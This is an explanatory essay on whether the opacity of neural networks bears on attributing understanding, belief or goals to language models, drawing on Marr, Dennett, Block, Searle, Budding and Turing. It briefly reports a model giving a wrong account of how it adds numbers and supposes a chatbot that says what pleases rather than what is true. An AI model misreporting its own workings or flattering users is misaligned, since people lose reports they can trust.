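# Does our inability to explain an AI model's internals change what we may infer about its cognition?

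## What is known and what is not known about a trained network

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is an artificial neural network. It consists of a very large number of simple arithmetic units that together predict what comes next in a text. Engineers can list every operation the network performs, but nobody can yet fully explain how those operations produce a sonnet or a working program. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters (their adjustable numbers) as a still unsolved problem.

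Some people argue that a trained network may well think because nobody can explain it, while others argue that it cannot think because it only predicts the next word. To assess either argument, we first have to specify which facts about the network are missing.

### How a network ends up with a procedure nobody chose

Each unit takes in some numbers, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

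output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The designers choose f. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University list common choices, including the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, and the logistic function, eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ), which converts any total t to a number between 0 and 1. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a language model, the network's inputs encode tokens (words or pieces of words), and its outputs give a probability for each possible next token.

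Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. The training program runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how far off the prediction was. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The program moves every weight a little way in that direction:

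new w = old w − r × ∂loss/∂w

Here r is a small step size. In this method, called gradient descent, the program repeats the step over an enormous body of text. Developers then train chatbots on examples of good answers and reward answers that pass some test, so "it only predicts the next word" is an incomplete description even of the training.

No one decides how the network should solve its problem. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but typically not the final values of the weights (Zednik, 2019, *Solving the Black Box Problem*). For this reason, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built. According to *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

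Developers can read every weight in a trained network, but the weights are hard to interpret. Zednik points out that networks often learn representations of abstract features that do not map neatly onto individual weights, and that the weights interact in ways that make it almost impossible to trace an input through to its output. Gyges similarly argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that we know what the network consists of, how training changes it and what quantity the training reduces, but have very little idea what solution the training found. Gyges accepts that calling that solution "just statistics" is correct, but the description gives very little information about it.

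### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for any system that processes information, and they make this boundary easier to state. The computational level describes what task the system performs and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents information and the steps by which it transforms it. The implementation level covers what physically carries out those steps. For a neural network, it is convenient to include the arithmetic of the units at the implementation level, along with the chips.

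Two chess programs described in azakai's June 2026 blog post, *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*, show why the middle level needs its own name. One program keeps a huge table of memorised positions and plays whatever move the table lists. The other, which has no table, searches possible lines of play to a depth of three moves, scores the resulting positions (three points for a knight, say, and five for a rook) and picks the line with the best score. The programs match at the top level, because both play chess, and both could run on the same hardware, such as a laptop, so they differ only at the middle level.

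You would play an odd move early to beat the program that uses a table of memorised positions, because it has no stored move to play once the game leaves those positions. You would beat the program that searches ahead by setting a trap that closes on the fourth move, which is beyond the depth of its search. Someone who knew only the rules of chess and the laptop's wiring would not know which plan to try.

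A trained network is like a chess program whose middle level, the algorithm, nobody wrote. We know its task because somebody specified it, and we know its arithmetic because somebody coded it. Researchers have to investigate whether it memorises, searches or does something that has no name yet. Even a successful search inside the network may not answer this question. *Three levels for large language model cognition* compares some research on language models to discoveries that Marr found unsatisfying, such as a single brain cell for recognising one's grandmother, because it shows where a concept sits in the network but not how the network uses it.

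The levels also show the flaw in the argument from next-word prediction. "It predicts the next word" describes the model's task and "it multiplies matrices" (grids of numbers, here the weights) describes its arithmetic, but neither describes the steps in between. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), call this mistake the Re-description Fallacy. Putting what the model does into other words cannot settle a dispute about the causal mechanisms by which it does it. But if a dispute about thinking turns out not to concern mechanisms, re-describing the task might be relevant.

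### What it means to call a process opaque

Philosophers were debating opacity before language models existed, mostly in connection with computer simulations. Most start from Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, which says that a process is opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at t. Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where X's nature makes that knowledge impossible.

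Strictly speaking, calling a network opaque is incomplete without specifying to whom and when. A chess program can be opaque to its opponent and clear to its programmer. A network that is opaque to an engineer this year may be less so next year, after good research, even if its weights haven't changed.

Zednik interprets an "epistemically relevant element" as a step or state that a person can cite to explain some other step or the final output. Which elements are relevant depends on what the person needs to explain. In Zednik's example, a bank uses a trained system to estimate the risk of lending to an applicant. The teller needs to know what kind of information goes in and which output to pass on. The engineer who has to fix the system needs to know about its internal variables. A full list of the weights would not help either of them much.

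Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too unclear and raises a dilemma about the size of the elements. If an element of a climate simulation is something large, like the state of the model climate at a given hour, scientists can know the elements well enough, so the simulation isn't opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

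In a thought experiment that takes the objection further, super-scientist Susan knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked that each is correct. She knows that a variable rose above 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier it stood above 0.8 and two other variables stood above 0.1. She has all the knowledge that Humphreys's definition requires, but she may still not grasp that the earlier values are the reason the variable rose above 1, or be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone differently.

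Beisbart calls the missing element understanding, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Alison Hills. To understand why something happened, a person must be able to follow an explanation and give it in her own words. She must also be able to work out what would have followed if the cause had been slightly different, and what might have led to a different outcome. Climate scientists often cannot do this for their own simulations. One British model projected that sea level would rise 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100, and without further runs it is extremely hard to say how that figure would change if the modellers treated clouds differently. Beisbart therefore defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise, so it isn't opaque merely because they haven't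 looked.

This account fits neural networks better than the older definition. An engineer with a complete printout of every multiplication behind one chatbot answer is in Susan's position, except that the engineer hasn't had time to read it. Humphreys's idea that opacity is relative to a person and a time is still worth keeping, and the two accounts can be combined. A process is then opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know, or does not understand, some of its relevant steps.

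A network can also be opaque in this way in its inference (why a given input leads to a given output) or in its training (how the data led to the weights), and one can be opaque while the other is not. A network with only two weights is easy to follow when it runs, but if thousands of examples adjusted those weights in a random order that nobody recorded, no one can reconstruct how they reached their values. In a decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, simple counts over the data may determine each branch, so the training is easy to explain. But if the tree has a million branches, no one could take in the whole of it. Size alone can therefore make inference opaque, even when the parts are simple. Claims about what a network understands or wants mostly concern what happens when it runs, so opaque inference bears on them most directly.

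### Is anything important unexplained?

Some cognitive scientists think it is mistaken and harmful to call neural networks opaque. In the May 2026 preprint *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel criticise what they call mysterianism, a word that normally stands for the view that the human mind is beyond human understanding. Applying it to engineered systems is, they write, "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that we know the structure of these networks because we designed and built them, and that we also know what they are for and what mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They accept that we cannot always predict or control the networks, but say the same is true of pendulums and databases, and nobody says that experts fail to grasp those. They blame the confusion on the word "understanding", which they say has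 no technical meaning in this debate and which people use to sell AI by making it mysterious.

The main argument compares a network with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Its formula is the one given above for a single unit, with the logistic function as f. In a passage that azakai quotes, Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are hundreds or thousands of units instead of one, suggesting that if we understand one unit, we understand them all.

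A very small case is enough to test this. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A single logistic unit cannot compute this. Its output counts as 1 when its probability is above one half, which happens exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0. For the unit to be correct when both inputs are 0, b must be 0 or less. For it to be correct when only one input is 1, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is at least 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

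The task becomes easy with two ReLU units and a weighted sum of their outputs, and there is more than one way to do it. Network A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). In effect, it counts the inputs that are on and subtracts twice any excess over one. Network B computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is the distance between the two inputs.

| Inputs | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
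| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½ | 1 | 0 |

Networks A and B have the same layout and kind of units. If the training data contain only the first four rows, both have zero loss, so the objective doesn't favor either. But they follow different procedures and disagree completely on the fifth row. Everything that Guest and colleagues list as known (the structure, the purpose, the function to approximate) is the same for both. Anyone can read the procedure off the weights in this example because there are only a handful of them, but nobody can do that with billions of weights.

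So we can't generalize from one unit to many, at least at the algorithmic level. The mathematical reason is the bend in f. As Antikythera's *Learning* explains, a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without the bend a deep network would be equivalent to a single layer. With it, enough units can approximate virtually any function. The blog post adds that a large enough network, run in a loop, can carry out any computation that a computer can.

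That last result concerns only what some network could do, and it covers lookup tables as much as clever reasoning. It does not establish whether gradient descent ever finds the more interesting procedures, which azakai concedes is an open question.

According to azakai, Guest and colleagues grant that we do not understand one thing, the data that the model stores in compressed form. This seems to concede more than they intend, because compression needs a method, and asking how a network compresses its data is again asking which algorithm it uses. In an example that azakai borrows from the writer Ted Chiang, you could shrink a file of a million sums by compressing the list itself, or by working out the rules of arithmetic and keeping a small calculator program instead.

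Researchers have sometimes worked out how a trained network performs a task. Gyges describes work suggesting that language models add whole numbers by turning each number into a position on a circle or a helix and rotating. No one could have inferred the rotation from the training objective or the formula for a unit. When a model is asked how it got the answer, its explanation is wrong: it describes carrying the digits, as children learn to do at school. Other teams have found representations of the board inside networks that play board games.

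Part of the disagreement is verbal, because the two sides use "the mechanism" for different things. In the philosophical definition by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adopts, a mechanism consists of component parts, their operations, and an organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. Guest and colleagues can point to the parts, operations and wiring of the whole network. Interpretability researchers, who try to find out what computations a trained network performs, want to know which parts produce the addition and how those parts are organised.

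Guest and colleagues are right that our ignorance about a trained network leaves no room for an unknown ingredient. Every multiplication is recorded, and the lack of an explanation of how they fit together is not evidence of anything more. They are also right that failing to predict a system is different from failing to understand it. azakai agrees with them about a single pendulum, even a chaotic double pendulum, but replies that physicists knew how individual particles collide long before they understood how large collections of particles behave, and that they learned something real from statistical mechanics, which closed the gap. That seems correct, and it leaves room for the moderate position that something important is unexplained at the algorithmic level and is the ordinary sort of thing scientists find out. Even azakai accepts that "it could be conscious" does not follow from "we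 don't know how it works", and defends only the claim that we don't know how it works.

It is harder to say how much of the middle level anyone will ever explain. Marr wrote in 1977 that some problems may be solvable only by many processes acting at once, with no description of their interaction simpler than the interaction itself. Gyges suspects that advanced networks are becoming like this, so that in some cases the shortest correct explanation of a network would be the network itself. Nobody has proved this for language models, and azakai sees no reason to expect an unsolvable mystery.

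### Working definitions of "understanding" and "goal"

The complaint that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these arguments is fair. The word can refer to the researcher's understanding of the network or to the network's supposed understanding of its subject. The abilities Hills describes can serve as a working definition for both. A system understands a subject to the degree that it can draw the right conclusions when the case changes, including in cases it has not met, and can reason back from a changed outcome to what would have produced it. By this definition, a chess program that plays badly once the game reaches a position outside its lookup table has very little understanding of chess.

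As a working definition, a goal is an outcome that a system tends to bring about across varied circumstances, by changing what it does when something blocks the usual route. The developers' training procedure pushed the weights towards low prediction error, but the finished network may or may not steer towards that, or towards anything, so the training objective is not automatically a goal in this sense. Neither definition refers to consciousness, and both leave open whether the abilities are enough by themselves or have to come from the right kind of internal process.

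## Deciding whether the attribution depends on what happens inside

How much it matters that nobody can explain a network depends on whether its abilities are enough by themselves to justify attributing cognition to it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of measured distances and answers 83% of the questions on a test correctly. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and answers only 76% correctly.

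An imaginary Dr Benchmark thinks that understanding consists, at least partly, in performing well, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only evidence of understanding, and concludes that EQUATION understands them better because it contains the relationship between time and distance. They agree on all the facts, including how both programs work. If they couldn't look inside the programs, only Dr Decode would lose relevant evidence.

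Philosophers disagree about belief in much the same way, and their theories give opacity very different roles.

### Attributing beliefs because it predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, you trace the electrical signals through the circuits, which would work in principle but take impractically long. From the design stance, you follow the program's instructions, assuming the machine carries them out properly. From the intentional stance, you assume the machine has certain information and goals, and predict that it will make the most rational move given them. Dennett thought the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat them as rational players.

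Dennett calls something an intentional system if someone can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The chess computer and a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another both qualify. Whether something is an intentional system therefore depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Alan Turing similarly thought that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on us.

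This definition doesn't say that the computer really has beliefs. You can call them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots", and you will predict the same move. Dennett took a similar line in the book *Brainstorms*. In a passage that *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes, he wrote that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires. (Later work, such as the essay "Real Patterns", gave beliefs a firmer standing.)

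On this account, opacity affects whether we would make the attribution, but not whether it is correct. Dennett recommends the intentional stance when we have reason to think that a system is well designed and no practical way to predict it from its design or its physics. That may be part of why "nobody can explain it" sounds like an argument for a mind. But the difficulty of the other methods is only a reason to try this one, and whether it succeeds depends on how well it predicts. If an engineer worked out the whole program tomorrow, the intentional stance would predict its moves exactly as well as before.

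Predictions made from the intentional stance fail wherever the design has a flaw, and Dennett notes that nobody can foresee those failures from that stance. So a user who wants to know when a language model will stop behaving sensibly still has a reason to find out how it works.

Some philosophers now apply a bolder version to language models. In their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Its first premise is that we reliably and literally say that a chatbot answered our question. Cappelen and Dever argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer, so whatever justifies saying this also justifies attributing beliefs and intentions to the chatbot, and we need no evidence about mechanisms. The first step seems weak, since people also say that a search engine answered their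 question, and few would conclude that it has intentions.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of things the believer tends to do. Gilbert Ryle, an early influence on the view, held that brittleness is just the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking, as Ned Block recounts in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Ryle thought mental states were like this too.

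Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, counts inferences and feelings as well as outward behaviour. Someone who believes that a ladder is safe will tend to climb it, say that it is safe, infer that a friend can use it, and feel surprised if a rung breaks. Someone who sincerely calls the ladder safe but won't climb it fits this pattern only partly, and there may be no further fact about whether that person really believes it. A language model that changes its answer when the user rephrases a question might be a similar in-between case. A dispositionalist wouldn't expect to resolve it by finding a sentence stored in the weights.

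Opacity still matters indirectly, because dispositions cover situations that nobody has tried. As with the two chess programs, someone who knows how LOOK-UP and EQUATION work can tell in advance that they will respond differently to a fall of two and a half seconds if the table lists only whole seconds. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason to look inside a system even if you think understanding consists entirely in abilities. For a dispositionalist, then, an explanation is a quicker way to learn facts about behaviour that more testing could also establish.

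It is hard to infer a single belief or desire from behaviour, because the same behaviour can come from many combinations of beliefs and desires. Block credits this old difficulty to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if she recognises it as ice cream and doesn't mind owing a favour in return. Similarly, a chatbot that agrees with its user may tend to say what is true or to say what pleases, and we can tell which only from cases where the truth is unwelcome.

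Schwitzgebel's inclusion of feelings raises another problem. Neither a behavioural test nor a diagram of the mechanism obviously shows whether a machine feels surprise.

### Belief as a state inside the system

According to representational views, a system believes something only if some state inside it stands for the relevant fact and the system uses that state in the right way. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for representation on which naturalistic theories have converged. In their example, a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural only if its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the sentence, reliably carry that information and the model uses it to choose the verb. Researchers can test the second condition by erasing the information and leaving everything else alone. If the model was using it, it should start writing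 things like "the keys is".

A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes trigger it too. When a bee does, the frog may have mistaken it for a fly, or it may have correctly detected a fly-or-bee. We can call it a mistake only if the state's function is to detect flies. Many philosophers think that a state gets its function from a history of selection, which for a network means its training.

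Some of the relevant facts may be about how a model was trained rather than about the finished network. Training a model to predict the next word seems to give its states only the function of tracking text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training on human preferences can give them the function of tracking the world, because it favours factually accurate answers. If they are right, someone could know exactly how a model runs and still need to know how it was trained before saying what its states represent.

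The standard for belief is even higher. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, cohere with other such states, be readable by the same method across different topics, and guide what the model says.

On these views, opacity hides decisive evidence. But to find out whether a model represents grammatical number, a researcher needs to understand one kind of state, what produces it and what it affects, but not most of the network.

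### Block's lookup table

Block gives the best-known argument that what happens inside a system matters even when its behaviour is perfect. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, in the sense in which all ordinary people have it. He argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. He uses "capacity" rather than "disposition" to put his opponents' view in its strongest form, since a person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid may lack the disposition but still has the capacity.

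He then describes a machine that has the capacity and, he thinks, no intelligence:

1. Consider every string of sentences that people could type, one after another, in an hour. There are finitely many, because there are finitely many strings of letters that anyone can type in that time.
2. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which the second party replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
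3. They record all these strings on tape.
4. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
5. The judge replies with C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Block's machine replies sensibly to anything the judge might say, but he concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the capacity to reply sensibly isn't sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

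The tape would be very long. Block takes an old estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. There are then (10¹⁵)ⁿ possible conversations of n sentences. For an hour's conversation, about 100 sentences, that is 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Even for ten sentences it is 10¹⁵⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

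Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. In a ten-sentence conversation the judge speaks five times, so the tree needs about (10¹⁵)⁵ = 10⁷⁵ replies, and more if the judge sometimes types nonsense.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly is a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes it. This seems right, but it means the argument gives us no reason to expect such a machine in practice.

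Block also denies that he is changing the meaning of "intelligent" to include something about the inside. He gives the example of Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each grandmaster's moves on the other's board, so that they are really playing each other. When we learn this, we withdraw our judgement that Jones is a genius, without changing the meaning of any word. Block doesn't require everything intelligent to work as we do. His argument excludes only processing as elementary as the machine's, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently.

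Responding to an early version of the paper, Dennett suggested that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Block reports that Dennett accepts this definition, and replies that it concedes the point because it puts a condition on what happens inside. So even Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, accepted a small restriction on the mechanism.

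The computer scientist Drew McDermott rejects the conclusion. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he argues that we judge the machine unintelligent because we look at the trivial program that searches the table, when we should consider the table as a whole. Suppose scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind, and we were willing to credit it with mental states. Automatic software optimisation could in principle turn that program into the table, without programmers having to think up any replies. McDermott thinks we should then credit the table with the same mental states, although it would run out after an hour.

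This undermines Block's remark that all the machine's intelligence is that of its programmers. But Block also says that the machine would be equally unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, because its processing is too simple. The remaining disagreement is about whether thinking done in advance still counts when a machine merely retrieves the results. Nobody has to settle this to judge a language model, because it does its computing when the user asks.

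A language model also can't be Block's machine. A model with a trillion weights has to store everything in those 10¹² numbers, while the tree for ten sentences needs 10⁷⁵ replies. Millière and Buckner reach the same conclusion from research showing that trained models memorise some of their training text word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so, and also write text that doesn't appear in it. We can know this without knowing how any model works.

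However, Block also describes a hybrid that combines far fewer stored conversations with a bag of tricks. The tricks are like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist and could turn "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" Counting a model's weights doesn't rule out a very large bag of tricks. To find out how far the model relies on tricks rather than general procedures, someone has to test it on unfamiliar cases or look inside.

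### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room (1980) also concerns a system that converses perfectly. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook in English while people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He identifies the symbols by their shapes and follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In a 2010 restatement, which Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) quote in *Do Zombies Understand?*, he says that it isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality", where intentionality means being about something.

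According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes he makes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would now contain two systems, and that asking the one that speaks English tells us nothing about the other.

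The argument relies heavily on intuition, and Block shows how easily intuitions about such cases shift. He reports William Lycan's suggestion that we imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside a person's sensory cortex. It might seem absurd that the molecules bouncing around us could amount to anyone's experience, but they do. Block thinks that a system in which little people shuffle symbols could be intelligent, depending on whether the causal relations among the system's states mirror those among ours.

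Searle's original targets were programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. The programmers had written the rules and knew what they were for. But people who accept the same account of how such a program works still disagree about whether it understands.

Goldstein and Stanovsky update the case with Z, an imaginary chatbot that passes every test anyone can devise and whose code, training data and weights are all public. They argue that people will still disagree about whether Z understands, because they mean different things by "understanding". Some mean performing a task at least as well as a human expert, while others also require subjective experience.

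Public weights alone don't explain how a model works. Even if researchers also published a complete account of Z's algorithm, anyone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness would still need a separate theory of which algorithms, if any, are conscious.

Goldstein and Stanovsky give less attention to people like Block, who care about the mechanism for reasons other than consciousness. They reply that Z can't be a lookup table, because a finite memory must run out on some test. That reply doesn't cover every mechanism that worries Block. He also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to work out what your fingers would type. It needn't store any conversations, and he thinks it is arguably unintelligent too, although he admits he has only sketched the argument. For Block, learning whether Z worked this way could change the verdict.

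### Tacit knowledge in language models

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding (2025) tries to identify the inner structure that would justify saying a language model knows something. She starts from the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. The account is meant to cover systems that do more than behave as if they followed rules, but don't store those rules explicitly the way an old-fashioned expert system does.

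As with Networks A and B, correct answers can leave the rule open: a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". To have tacit knowledge of a rule, according to Davies, a network must satisfy three constraints:

- **Semantic description.** Its inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism inside the network, a "causal common factor", must produce all of them. One mechanism might handle every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, for example.
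- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that share a meaning must have some property in common that engages the mechanism.

A network that has memorised each question and answer separately does not meet the requirement of causal systematicity, even if all its answers are correct. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to something inside the network, can show whether the answers were memorised separately or depend on a common factor. If all the answers about the Eiffel Tower depend on a common factor, changing it should change all of them, whereas changing one memorised pair should affect only that pair.

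Davies himself thought that neural networks couldn't meet the constraint of syntactic structure. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no identical property that could engage the mechanism. Budding relaxes the constraint. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks this similarity is enough to send similar inputs down the same path.

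As evidence of causal systematicity, she cites experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a model's activations until it could no longer complete sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored the activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. When they altered the weights there to give the tower a new location, the model's answers to paraphrases mostly changed too, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. After one edit placed the tower in Berlin, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to it.

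Budding calls this compelling but preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge. The edits sometimes didn't carry over to paraphrases, and sometimes they affected unrelated facts. A later study by Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other places in the model worked about as well, so the restoration method may not show where the common factor is. A successful edit shows that many answers depend on what happens at that point, but not that the model originally stored the fact there. The experiments used GPT-J, an early model, and Budding says only that it is reasonable to assume newer models are similar.

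Even so, they show how to test for a particular inner structure without explaining the whole network. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any fuller sense, which might require a concept of a city or a capital. Her result would probably not persuade Searle, who could accept every finding about the common factor and still deny that the model understands what it writes about Paris.

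Millière and Buckner find the same dependence on definitions when they ask whether language models can reason. If reasoning means revising your beliefs because you take your premises to support a conclusion, a model without beliefs can't do it, whatever anyone finds inside. If it means applying general procedures to structured representations, they think there is increasingly suggestive evidence, from behaviour and from inside networks, that models of this kind can reason, at least in principle. They conclude that people who seem to disagree about the facts may be trying to explain different things.

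The effect of opacity on an attribution therefore varies with the view:

| View | What makes the attribution correct | What opacity does |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretivism | Ascribing beliefs and goals predicts the system's behaviour well | Irrelevant, except as a practical reason to try the intentional stance |
| Dispositionalism | The system has the right pattern of dispositions | Irrelevant in principle for behaviour, but hides a short cut to facts about untested situations; leaves any dispute about feelings where it was |
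| Representational and causal-structure views | The right states or mechanisms inside the system produce its behaviour | Hides decisive evidence, though researchers may need to uncover only part of the network |
| Views that require consciousness | The system has subjective experience as well as the relevant abilities | Leaves the dispute where it was, unless we also have a theory of which mechanisms are conscious |

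## Working out how much ignorance of the mechanism counts as evidence

A language model's opacity is an obstacle for anyone who thinks the right internal process matters, but some people treat the opacity itself as a sign of intelligence. Alan Turing wrote in a 1948 report that if we can explain and predict a machine's behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, did not. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he said similarly that as soon as we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we stop regarding it as thinking and see it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

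Weizenbaum (1966) made much the same point about ELIZA, his program that imitated a psychiatrist. Once someone explains such a program in plain enough language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and it turns out to be a collection of procedures that are each easy to understand. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted his paper to change readers' view of ELIZA in this way.

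All three remarks are about how people react to an explanation. They don't by themselves show that a system nobody can explain is more likely to be intelligent.

### Is the observer's reaction part of intelligence?

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, argues that Turing was making a claim about the concept of intelligence, which is stronger than a remark about psychology. The relevant part of his 1948 report is headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Proudfoot takes an emotional concept to be what philosophers now call a response-dependent one, meaning that people's responses are part of what the concept is about. In a response-dependent theory of colour, the standard example, something is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions.

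The matching condition for computers comes from Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a human and tries to tell which is which:

x is intelligent if, in an unrestricted imitation game, x appears intelligent to an average interrogator.

"Unrestricted" means that the interrogator can raise almost any topic, and "average" excludes experts on machines. Proudfoot also requires the game to take place in the actual world, so merely possible machines such as Block's lookup table don't count. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a computer that fails the test may still be intelligent. On this account, intelligence depends only partly on the observer. Proudfoot (2014) notes in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* that Turing thought the machine's own properties mattered too.

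Other scholars think that Turing was describing a source of error. The philosopher Peter Millican, for example, takes him to be concerned with overcoming prejudice. On this interpretation, finding out a machine's rules changes only our opinion of it. We can't tell from Turing's remark whose opinion is wrong. The person who doesn't know the rules may be imagining intelligence that isn't there, or the person who knows them may be refusing to recognise real intelligence.

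The word "temptation" fits the second interpretation well, but the remark introduces an experiment that fits Proudfoot's better. A weak chess player plays against either another weak player or a "paper machine", a person working out each move from written rules, and has to guess which it is. Turing had tried something similar and reported that playing against a paper machine felt like a contest with something alive. The experiment tests the player's response, and nobody inspects the rules. During the 1952 broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman likewise said that Turing's test doesn't let you go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Proudfoot reports that Turing agreed.

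Even if Proudfoot is right, that gives the argument from opacity little support, because what experts don't know has almost no role in her condition. The condition mentions an average interrogator, who doesn't know how the machine works whether or not its engineers do. If researchers worked out a language model's whole algorithm, the average interrogator would respond to the model as before. The verdict could change only if the explanation became common knowledge and interrogators started using it to spot the machine. If Turing was describing an error, there is even less reason to count our ignorance in the machine's favour.

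### Do people who know less about AI see more magic in it?

Psychologists can test Turing's claim about people's reactions, but the best evidence so far is indirect. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies of how people's knowledge of AI relates to their receptivity, or willingness to use it. The researchers measured knowledge mostly with multiple-choice tests, because people are poor judges of how much they know.

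In one study, 1,006 people from a representative US sample took a 25-question test and rated how magical AI seemed to them. Each additional correct answer predicted a rating 0.09 points lower. In another, 1,000 online participants took a different 17-question test. Each additional correct answer predicted a rating 0.13 points lower for magic and 0.14 points lower for awe, but 0.07 points higher for how capable AI is. The less knowledgeable participants in the second study tended to rate AI as less capable, so a higher opinion of its performance doesn't explain their greater sense of magic and awe.

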